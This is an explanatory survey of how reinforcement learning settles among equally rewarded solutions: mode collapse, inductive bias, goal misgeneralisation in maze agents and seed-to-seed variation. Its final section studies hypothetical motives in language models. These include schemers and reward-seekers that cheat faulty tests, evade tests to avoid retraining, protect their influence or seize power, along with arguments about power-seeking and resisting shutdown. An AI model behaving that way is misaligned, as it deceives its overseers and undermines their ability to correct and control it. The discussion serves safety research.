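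*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the plain-gradient equation for any set of rewards. It concludes that the probability ratio between two outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, even when the rewards are equal. For tied answers under the plain gradient, the collapse does happen, but the ratio doesn't grow exponentially, because its growth rate falls towards zero along with p(C).

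According to their abstract, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. This is true of the natural gradient, which makes a better answer overtake a worse one exponentially. But when two answers tie, the difference is zero and their ratio doesn't change. So neither kind of gradient makes one tied answer overtake the other exponentially.

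Sinha and colleagues also argue that regularisation only opposes the collapse and cannot remove its cause. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new objective has a single best policy, which keeps the 3:1 ratio. Training that reaches this policy will not have collapsed, however small the penalty weight. With a very small weight, though, the pull back towards the original ratio is weak, and a run could easily end before it has much effect.

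### Does reinforcement learning find the closest solution?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty selects the policy closest to the original model in KL divergence among those that solve a new task. For the three answers, that policy would give A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25. The plain-gradient calculation instead ends with a policy that gives only A, which is farther from the original model.

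The two results differ because they describe different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards of 0 or 1 by treating each update as two steps. The first discards the wrong answers from the current policy and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The second fits the model to the result as closely as possible. Starting from probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the first step gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A model with a free logit for each answer can fit this arbitrarily closely, so a single round is enough and the ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1.

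In practice, a gradient step moves the policy only a small part of the way to the target. At first, it raises A's logit three times as much as B's, because A has three times the probability. If the target stayed fixed at 0.75 and 0.25, later steps would return the policy to those probabilities. But each new target is computed from the latest policy, in which A is already more than three times as likely as B, so later steps don't correct the excess.

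The theorem also requires the set of policies that the model can represent to have a particular mathematical shape, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. They extend the result to imperfect fitting, provided that the errors add up to a finite total. But a finite total does not determine the ratio. One imperfect fit with an error of only about 0.09 could change the ratio from 3:1 to 9:1, and perfect fits after that would keep it at 9:1.

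The claim that reinforcement learning ends close to the starting policy is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it ends at the closest policy with the highest reward. A policy that always gives A has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting policy, compared with the minimum of 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, could end at 2.30 if all the examples used B. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to strengthen likely solutions, though it may not preserve their proportions.

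Shenfeld and colleagues tested their idea by measuring forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. In their ParityMNIST experiment, a small network was given an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so each image had five equally good answers. The researchers first trained the network both on this task and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised the clothes.

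Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the correct parity, while supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting at the same accuracy on the new task. Across both methods, a curve based only on the KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

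The researchers also calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's answers and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This supports the link between distance and forgetting, but also suggests that reinforcement learning had not found the closest solution.

They repeated the comparison with a language model of 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and with a larger model that controlled a simulated robot. Reinforcement learning used GRPO or a similar method, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. With reinforcement learning, the language models improved on the new task while their performance on unrelated tests stayed nearly constant. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that performance. KL divergence predicted the language models' forgetting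 with an R² of 0.71. These R² values measure how well distance predicts forgetting, not how often training selects the nearest of several equally good policies.

To find out why reinforcement learning changed the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own current answers, and two used answers collected elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original, whether or not they learned from wrong ones.

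Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most of their comparisons, except with Llama models that learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had produced before training still caused considerable forgetting, but collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

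Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation in preserving old behaviour may depend on what the starting model can already do. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a policy with a single peak of probability lost slightly more of its old behaviour under reinforcement learning than under imitation, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the policy began with a second peak near the new task, it lost 0.12 under imitation, while reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. A model that already has some tendency towards the new behaviour can strengthen it without losing the old one.

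### Collapse onto one of several good outcomes

Sinha and colleagues built a grid in which a policy could reach either of two outcomes with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to one outcome and seven to the other. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples reached the outcome with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. That outcome would account for 83% of samples if every path were equally likely, so the number of paths favored it from the start and training increased its share further.

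Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the fraction of the group that had the same outcome. Suppose a group of eight answers contains two copies of A, one of B and five of C, and that A and B each earn a reward of 1. After scaling, each A gets 4 and B gets 8, so A and B each receive 8 in total. In the three-answer example, the exact version of this method has a stable end point where A and B each have probability 0.5. In the grid, the method kept both outcomes at similar frequencies.

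When rewards differ, inverse probability scaling pushes the policy toward giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Two answers worth 1 and 0.5 would get probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, for an average reward of 0.83, although always giving the better answer would earn 1. The method is therefore a pure tie-breaker only when all the rewarded answers earn the same amount, and otherwise it changes which policies are best.

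Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid answers. They measured the share of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct block structures from a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
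| Find logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both versions included a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. This penalty would preserve any strong preference the starting model had for a few answers, so such a preference could also explain a low share. The comparison still shows that changing how training credits tied answers can greatly increase how many of them a model gives. Results also depended on the method's settings, ranging from 17.6% to 43.9% on the causal task with different group sizes and limits on the scaling.

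Some training methods make the starting ratio between equally rewarded answers more uneven, even when they reach their best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a copy of the model is given one of the model's own correct answers and acts as the teacher. The teacher tends to assign more probability to answers that resemble the one it was given.

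In the three-answer example, once training considers only correct answers, A would be the teacher's demonstration three times out of four. Suppose that a demonstration doubles the teacher's probability for the answer it shows and halves the probability for the other correct answer. With almost no KL penalty, Nicolicioiu and colleagues' formula turns the 3:1 ratio into nearly 6:1. As the model changes, A will be the demonstration even more often, and the ratio can rise again.

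In a simulation, a policy chose among 100 actions divided into four equal blocks, two of which earned a reward. GRPO kept both rewarded blocks in use at every positive penalty weight tested, while self-distillation settled on one of those blocks regardless of the weight.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs. Each training graph had both short and long routes to a target, and every correct route earned the same reward. Self-distillation did well on similar graphs, even when the model had only one attempt. But it failed completely on a test where some of the usual routes were broken, apparently because the model had learned only the easy ones. GRPO also used a fairly narrow range of routes, but adding a reward for variety widened it considerably.

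### When the tied solutions are whole strategies

Long mathematical solutions rarely repeat exactly, so Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group them into strategies. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if training on either one makes the other more likely and training on the remaining solutions affects both similarly. In a sample of correct solutions to mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched methods a person would recognise.

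Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. The theorem assumes large training and test sets from the same distribution, a very small learning rate, and some correct and some incorrect test answers throughout the period it covers. It also requires the typical solution length to lie within a range that depends on the learning rate, a condition that common settings for language models satisfy. The result doesn't extend to every algorithm that maximises reward. In a case with three answers, two of them correct, the natural policy gradient keeps both correct answers indefinitely.

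In the paper's experiments, accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose and then fell abruptly. This happened with two families of models and five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Losing all but one of several equally good strategies can lower accuracy if the remaining one doesn't work on every problem. For example, algebra and geometry may work equally well on one problem, but a model that always uses algebra may fail on another that needs geometry.

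Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the fall in accuracy. They prove that the number of usable strategies must grow with accuracy and with the number of test questions, assuming that different questions mostly have different answers. Training reduces the number of strategies until there are too few to sustain the accuracy. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't determine when accuracy will fall.

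They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent concentration on one strategy. The theorem assumes that one strategy has a higher effective reward than the others. When the penalty weight is small, even a slight gap in effective reward can outweigh the ratio of the strategies' starting probabilities. A KL penalty therefore preserves a mix of strategies much better when their rewards tie exactly than when they nearly tie, as they do when the strategies succeed at slightly different rates.

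Their own method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model for several different strategies on each problem and adds a term that stops any one of them from dominating. It was more accurate than the other methods by up to 13.4 percentage points with Qwen models and 11.5 with Phi models. Because it changes both the prompts and the balance between strategies, the improvement doesn't cleanly measure how much the loss of strategies had reduced accuracy.

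### Chance in the sampled answers

So far the calculations have used exact averages, but a real algorithm samples only a few answers at a time. If it draws answers from the starting policy in groups of eight, B is missing from 43% of the groups. In about 11% of groups, B appears more often than A, and the update may then favour B even though the average update favours A.

Rad and colleagues compare this effect to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The size of the fluctuations is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them. Under the natural policy gradient, the average update doesn't change the ratio between A and B, so only sampling can change it.

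Drift can eliminate an answer quickly when each update follows the sample closely. Suppose C has already disappeared, A and B have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and each update sets the new probabilities equal to the proportions in a group of eight answers. There is a 10% chance that all eight are A, which eliminates B in one update. If both remain, the process repeats until one is lost. A's expected share stays at 0.75, so A remains in three-quarters of runs and B in the rest.

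GRPO makes much smaller updates, and it makes none when every answer in a group earns the same reward. When C's probability is 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer, so the other 92% leave the ratio between A and B unchanged. Most of the drift therefore happens early, while the model still makes mistakes. Two runs with the same model, reward and settings can end that period with different ratios. If B is more likely than A by then, the plain gradient will then favour B.

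## What decides behaviour in situations training never reached

When several answers tie for the highest reward in training, the model sometimes gives each of them, so the updates act on them directly. Updates can't act directly on the mouse's moves in a maze that training leaves out. But the same weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) produce its moves in every maze, so each update also changes what it would do in mazes it has never seen.

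### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. In training the features always appear together, the first with a value of 1 and the second with a value of 3, and the correct output is 1. Every pair of weights that satisfies

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

fits perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the first feature, and (0, 1/3) uses only the second.

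Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, so every step raises w₂ three times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, they keep that proportion and end at (0.1, 0.3). The output is then 0.1 when the first feature appears alone and 0.9 when the second does. The larger feature accounts for 90% of the output, although the training data gave no reason to prefer it. Its share would be 80% if it were twice as large as the other feature, and 99% if it were ten times as large.

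Of all the pairs that fit, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squared weights. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) describes reaching this smallest solution as a widely known property of gradient descent on linear models. The property depends on starting from zero. If earlier training had left the weights at (0.5, 0), gradient descent would end at (0.55, 0.15), and the smaller feature would contribute 55% of the output. If the weights started at (1, 0), they would not change, because that pair already fits.

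The corner and the cheese also appear together throughout the mouse's training. If the corner is easier for the network to detect, it corresponds to the larger feature. A similar effect may explain why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents misgeneralised more in the dish game when six input layers showed the dish and one showed the cheese. A linear model with seven equal inputs would give each a weight of 1/7, so the six dish layers would contribute 86% of the output.

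Deep networks aren't linear, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that a similar rule predicts much of what maze agents do. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, then gave some agents a second stage of training with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, placing two objects in each maze.

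Agents that had seen only one object at a time had never been rewarded for choosing one object over another, but their choices were still fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, a single score for each object, set separately for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest.

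Brown and Young's model of these preferences has ten variables per agent, as many as there are colours and shapes. Training shifts the variables in a direction set by the goal object's features, roughly until the agent values that object enough to pursue it reliably. The move from (0.5, 0) to (0.55, 0.15) in the linear example is the same kind of shift. As in that example, the agents kept preferences from the first stage, and a feature new in the second stage gained less value if the two goals shared another feature.

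The model uses only 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents, and settings fitted to one-stage agents also predicted the choices of two-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm.

### States that training visits by accident

In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which states it learns from. Razin and colleagues studied this in a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, where the policy, called a controller, is meant to keep a list of numbers close to zero. If the starting states used in training don't cover every direction in which the numbers can vary, infinitely many controllers perform optimally in training. They act alike from the training states but can act in any way in the missing directions.

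Suppose the state is two numbers that swap places at every step unless the controller intervenes. The controller can add any amount to either number, and the penalty is the sum of their squares over time. Training always starts from (1, 0). At first the controller does nothing, so the state alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first update therefore improves the controller's response to both states, even though training never starts from (0, 1).

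If the two numbers stay in place instead of swapping, training that starts from (1, 0) never reaches (0, 1). The table shows the next state under the trained controller, calculated from Razin and colleagues' formulas.

| Behaviour without control | Steps per run | Next state from (1, 0) | Next state from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers swap | 2 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Numbers swap | 18 | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
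| Numbers stay in place | Any | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

All three controllers are optimal in training. When the numbers swap, the controller also learns to remove 50% or 90% of the error from a start that training did not include. It learns nothing about that start when the numbers stay in place.

Razin and colleagues prove that a controller trained from zero does nothing in any state at right angles to all the states it encountered in training. For systems that cycle through D directions, like the swapping numbers, they also prove that one measure of the remaining error is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² of what it would be without extrapolation, where H is the number of steps. For systems with random dynamics, they prove that the first update helps on average. The guaranteed gain is only about 0.01% for five numbers and two steps, so the theorem shows that some extrapolation occurs but not that it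 is useful.

Their experiments showed larger effects. With five numbers and five steps, controllers extrapolated substantially in the cycling and random systems but not in the one that left the numbers in place. The researchers also trained neural networks to balance a pendulum and to fly a simulated quadcopter. An untrained network applies almost no control, so early in training both systems fell through lower positions. The trained networks handled unseen starts at lower heights almost perfectly. Changing the training objective produced other controllers that did well from the training starts but badly from the new ones, so good performance in training did not by itself guarantee extrapolation.

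These results also limit what we can infer from the two-feature example. The smallest-weight optimal controller does nothing in the missing directions, but policy gradient finds a different optimal controller when the system explores those directions.

This kind of exploration can't determine whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, because the mouse can't move the cheese.

### How much room a solution takes up

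Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to find solutions that occupy a large share of the possible settings, and these also tend to generalise well. The main alternative is that the path gradient descent takes matters more, because it leads to solutions that may be rare among those that fit.

A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies the first idea to the goals that agents learn. If a network has three weights and a simple goal fixes only one, the weight settings that produce that goal form a surface. If a more complex goal fixes two, the settings form a line, which a search is less likely to hit. The post suggests this is why CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may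 matter more. Counting arguments about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later, also depend on whether the number of solutions predicts what training finds.

In the two-feature example, suppose someone draws both weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps only the pairs that fit almost exactly. The average of these pairs is (0.1, 0.3), which relies mostly on the larger feature and is the solution gradient descent finds every time it starts from zero. But individual pairs vary a great deal, and in about a third of them the smaller feature contributes more than half of the output.

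Researchers call this random procedure "guess and check". It quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. With two possible labels, a random rule has a one in 4.3 billion chance of labelling 32 examples correctly. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) used the procedure to separate the effects of the network's design from those of gradient descent. With up to 32 training examples, their random networks generalised worse than networks trained by gradient descent. A later study by Yang and colleagues used much more data and a method from physics. It found that in many models, the most common accuracy among well-fitting networks matched or exceeded that of highly optimised gradient descent.

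Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between to see whether the amount of data explained the disagreement. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a random walk through the possible networks to estimate how many had each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk steered away from accuracies it had already visited often. For the smallest of three network designs, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images with the average test accuracy from gradient descent. The last column gives the first group's error rate divided by the second's.

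| Images | Number in training | Typical random network | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

The gap in accuracy shrank as the number of images grew, as it did in most of the other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data accumulate. That may be right, but the gap has to shrink anyway as both accuracies approach 100%. For the digits, the ratio of error rates rose from 1.7 to 2.2, so by that measure the advantage of gradient descent grew.

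Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. They believe their result for wide networks is the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

Theory can also explain why random networks generalise at all. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) relates this generalisation to the probability that a random network fits the data. As Pakman and colleagues explain it, if a random network implements the true rule with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p attempts, but the number of examples needed to rule out the wrong candidates grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A rule with a probability of one in a million therefore needs about twice as many examples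 as one with a probability of one in a thousand. Simple rules tend to be much more probable than complex ones because many weight settings produce them.

Guess and check is impractical for a full-sized language model, but researchers can estimate the volume around a network they have already trained. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far they could move the trained weights in random directions before the outputs changed by more than a small amount. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of drawing such a network at random as one in a number with 360 million zeros.

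Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers, one of which they had trained to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the training images. That network ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for much of training, until it began to overfit. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't pick networks in exact proportion to their volume, but they find a weaker version of the hypothesis reasonable, one that compares whole regions of good solutions. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and their comparison doesn't show whether ordinary training found the better network because of its larger volume.

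Most of these studies measure generalisation on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The corner policy would pass such a test, because it reaches the cheese in every new maze where the cheese is in the corner. Volume helps explain the mouse's behaviour only if it favours simple solutions and going to the corner is simpler than going to the cheese.

### Simplicity in the cheese maze

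Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, measured the complexity of policies in an open grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese. They extended singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning trades accuracy against complexity, to reinforcement learning. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the volume of nearby, almost equally good weight settings shrinks as less extra loss is permitted. Cutting the permitted loss to a tenth divides this volume by about 10^λ, so a simple policy, which has a low λ, has a larger volume of these settings around it.

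The theory describes an idealised learner that spreads probability over all weight settings and updates it after each run. After n runs, the learner prefers the region with the lowest value of approximately

nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's average regret. A simpler policy can therefore beat a better one for a while. Suppose its λ is lower by 203 but its regret is higher by 0.01. The formula has the learner switch to the better policy after about 250,000 runs. If the difference in regret were 0.001, the switch would take about three million.

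If the two policies have equal regret, the learner never switches away from the simpler one. The simpler policy's advantage is a factor of about n to the power of the difference in λ, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference. According to this theory, any difference in reward eventually outweighs simplicity, so simplicity has a lasting effect only when the policies tie exactly.

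In the experiment, the cheese was in the corner in about 40% of runs and in a random square in the rest. The researchers trained 25 networks, and the policies typically went through three stages.

| Stage | Behaviour | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Go to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Go directly to the cheese | 329 |

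If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have headed for the corner, even though the training data included many mazes that distinguished the two goals. This supports the idea that going to the corner is simpler, at least for this network. The coefficient also fell slowly during the third stage while the behaviour hardly changed, so training continued to move towards simpler networks among those that behaved alike.

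The order of the stages fits the theory, but it also fits the commenter's view that some things are easier to learn first. The policies in the three stages did not tie, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happens between policies that earn equal reward. The theorem assumes that no run can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which is true when actions have predictable results but often false when chance is involved. Elliott and colleagues say that the relationship between their idealised learner and gradient descent is still an open problem.

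### Runs that differ only in the random seed

If training can reach several solutions with equal scores, repeating it with a new random seed may produce a different one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

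Two copies of an image classifier gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images of objects in unusual settings. A larger classifier with 86.2% accuracy had the same problem. Models that detect eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training. Language models with almost equal accuracy differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

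D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from those caused by training data that reward the wrong feature, which should appear in every run. Variation between seeds is good evidence that the training data left something undecided, but agreement is weaker evidence that they settled it, because a strong inductive bias can break a tie the same way every time. In the two-feature example, gradient descent from zero always ends at (0.1, 0.3).

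Variation between random seeds also makes it harder to compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulated medical-imaging results to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

Language models seem more stable, at least on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and reports highly consistent training across seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much such models differ in their next-word predictions. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was better for common words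 than for rare ones, so even for large models, the average can hide differences in the cases that were rarest in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such differences in agents' goals. They reused the maze in which agents trained to reach a yellow line had usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In the original version, shrinking the agent's image had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference in visibility and trained 100 agents, each with a different seed. Changing the seed also changed the training mazes.

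Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and both groups navigated competently. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. With a plain black background, agents' choices between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape is therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel. Brown and Young's agents, trained on other objects and colours, mostly followed shape.

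Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 500 produces such an agent, a developer who repeats the training 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider even that many repetitions infeasible for the most advanced AI models.

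## Competing motives that earn the same reward in language models

Language models can do the same task for different reasons and earn the same reward. A coding agent that passes every test may be aiming to give the user a working program, to earn a high reward, or to be released so that it can pursue something else later. On tasks with sound tests, all three aims can produce the same program and therefore the same reward. As with the mouse's goals, "aim" and "motive" describe patterns in behaviour and don't imply that the model wants anything.

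### How a motive gains influence

The behavioral selection model, proposed by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a way of predicting which motives training will favour. In this model, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects its actions, and it gains influence by causing actions that get it selected. For example, a pattern might make a robot more likely to reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in view. If reaching earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, so the pattern has more influence on later behaviour. One way to measure a pattern's influence would be to remove it and calculate the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after.

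A motive is a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI expects to bring about some result. Mallen draws a causal diagram to judge how strongly training favours a motive. The AI's actions affect test results and a reward model's score, which determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the motive has after training, and that influence affects what the AI can bring about later. Training favours a motive if pursuing its result also increases its influence.

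Whether training strengthens a motive depends partly on the options available to the AI. Suppose an AI wants a high reward figure in a log file. If its best option is to pass the tests, doing so raises both the logged figure and the actual reward, so training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log without affecting the reward used in training, editing the log doesn't strengthen the motive.

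Mallen describes three kinds of motive that can earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers aim for reward, for influence after training, or for something closely tied to either. Schemers seek influence as a means to a later result, such as long-term power. The third kind, which Mallen calls a kludge, is a mix of narrower drives. One drive might aim to pass tests in coding tasks and another to please the reward model in conversation.

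The table compares how competent agents with these motives might act. In the "open offer" experiment, developers credibly promise a high reward for a harmful act.

| Aim | Sound tests | A faulty test | Open offer | Little oversight after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | Passes | Reports the fault and fails | Declines | Acts as intended |
| Reward | Passes | Cheats and passes | Accepts | Probably still does what training would reward |
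| Its own influence | Passes | Cheats and passes | Declines, to avoid retraining | Protects its influence |
| A later goal | Passes | Cheats and passes | Declines, to avoid retraining | May try to take power |
| A patchwork of drives | Passes | Cheats and passes | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |

If every task has sound tests, all five rows tie. If some tasks have a faulty test that no honest program can pass, the intended motive earns less than the others. An agent that wants to help can still earn the maximum reward, though, if training also gives it the false belief that developers want it to special-case the tests. Correcting that belief might be enough to repair the agent.

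When several motives earn the same reward, other factors determine which one a model learns. A single general aim may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives. It also works in new environments, where none of the listed drives may be suitable, so varied training favours general aims. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate drive for each may be enough. Pressure for speed may disfavour schemers, models that seek reward in training to serve a later goal, because they have to work out why reward helps that goal. A schemer that never does anything in training except seek reward might also lose the later goal through disuse. The intended motive has an advantage if pretraining and the developers' instructions make it prominent.

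Developers also test models before release and retrain those that do badly. A test that openly offers a chance to misbehave exposes a model that takes it, but not a schemer that recognises the test and declines. This further selection can therefore favour either the intended motive or competent scheming.

Mallen acknowledges several omissions. Early events can have lasting effects, as when an AI that gets caught trying a cheat never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more. AIs might pass on aims to one another through shared memory, much as people pass on a culture. Very capable AI workers might one day shape the motives of new models in detail. In a later clarification, Mallen regretted not emphasizing reflection more, in which AIs think about and revise their aims, and said it might turn out to be the main cause of their motives.

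### Counting the motives that fit

A counting argument starts from the number of possible motives of each kind. Its general form, as *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out, is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how this applies to scheming. Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well in training, while far fewer goals would make a model behave well without scheming. The strict version of the argument treats all the goals as equally likely. A looser version, which Carlsmith takes more seriously, drops that assumption but still gives scheming a substantial probability because so many scheming goals would do well in training.

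Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns to answer yes or no and must then handle 20 new cases. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to answer them, all compatible with perfect training answers, but only 211 get at least 18 right. If every way were equally likely, networks would almost never succeed on new cases, yet trained networks often do.

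The count also depends on how finely one divides the possible goals. "Wants paperclips" is one goal, but it becomes a thousand if each size of paperclip counts separately, even though training is the same. The total probability is what matters. If a thousand scheming goals are each a millionth as likely as seeking reward, together they are only a thousandth as likely. A counting argument therefore needs a justified measure of how likely training is to produce each goal. One candidate is the volume of weight settings that produce that goal.

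Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and wrote that arguments about scheming had received too little attention and that experiments were the most promising source of evidence. One commenter agreed that the strict version was very weak and thought the looser one only slightly better. Another replied that networks generalise because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent overfitting, whereas nobody yet knows which techniques prevent scheming. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers from good generalisation that scheming won't happen, but it doesn't supply the missing measure. In CoinRun, countless goals fitted the training levels, and the agents mostly learned to run right or towards the wall. This wrong goal was simple, and counting all the fitting goals equally would not have predicted it.

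People sometimes cite a theorem about power-seeking to support counting arguments. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or enter a hall that leads to any of three rooms, and it stays wherever it ends up. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution and delay hardly matters, one of the rooms is best three times out of four, so most reward functions favour staying on.

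The theorem counts reward functions according to what is optimal for each. It does not show which of the policies that tie under a given reward will result from training. If training did produce an agent that competently pursued a randomly drawn long-term goal, the theorem would help explain why that agent might resist being switched off, but it gives no reason to think that training draws goals at random. Turner has since argued against using counts of this kind to predict scheming.

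### Why a broad solution can be easier to learn

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples provides more direct evidence about which solution it learns when several fit the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would have fitted the examples too, so the examples alone don't explain why the models learned the broader behaviour.

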